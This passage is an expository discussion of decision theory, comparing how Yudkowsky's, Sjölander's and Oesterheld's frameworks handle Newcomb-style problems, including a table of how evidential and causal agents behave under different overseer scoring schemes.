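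Another difficulty arises if the predictor ignores the participant and simulates a follower of Yudkowsky's theory instead. The simulated agent takes one box, so the predictor fills the opaque box for everyone. A causal theorist takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. A follower of Yudkowsky's theory takes one box and leaves with $1,000,000, because the simulation runs her own procedure and would have taken both boxes if she did. Her advocates can call the problem unfair because the contents of the opaque box depend on the participant's decision only when she is the participant. A causal theorist can answer that everyone faces the same full box, and that one-boxers received special treatment in the original problem.

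Yudkowsky's restriction to decision-determined problems narrows his claim, as long as he says only that his theory does best on those problems. It protects the theory from counterexamples if he uses it to dismiss a case without an independent way to tell which problems are decision-determined. Sjölander's measure of performance avoids the question of whether a problem is fair by counting every effect a theory has on its followers, but it does so only from a policy-maker's standpoint.

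### Restrictions that keep a proof manageable

Oesterheld leaves problems out for a more practical reason. He models reinforcement learning as an agent trying to maximise the score an overseer gives it. The overseer bases the score on how much utility it expects the agent's act to produce, so the result may depend on two decision theories, one for choosing the act and one for calculating the score. In his versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is 90% accurate.

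| What the overseer sees | EDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| The money | one box | both |
| Only the act, scored by EDT | one box | one box |
| Only the act, scored by CDT | both | both |

If the overseer sees how much money the agent receives, its score doesn't depend on whether the act is evidence that the box is full, so the agent's choice depends on its own decision theory. If the overseer sees only the act and uses evidential decision theory (EDT), it scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. The agent's choice causes that score, so even an agent using causal decision theory takes one box.

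Oesterheld considers only single decisions because decision theories usually apply only to those. He also assumes that the agent has already learned a model of its world. The single decision may be the choice of a policy, so his results cover some sequences of decisions. He acknowledges that choosing a policy can differ from choosing each act separately, as in the absent-minded driver problem, but leaves that issue aside.

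Assuming that an agent already has a finished model leaves out a real difficulty, because the agent may never acquire the model that would lead it to take one box. Bell and colleagues' learners, for example, took both boxes because their records always favoured doing so. Oesterheld makes no claim about such learners and leaves it to later research to find out which decision theory existing learning algorithms follow.

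He also excludes the dependence between an agent and its copy, because standard causal graphs can't represent it. His proofs still apply if one adds a node for their shared computation and treats it as an ordinary cause. Adding a new kind of non-causal link instead would require reworking the proofs, though he expects similar results.
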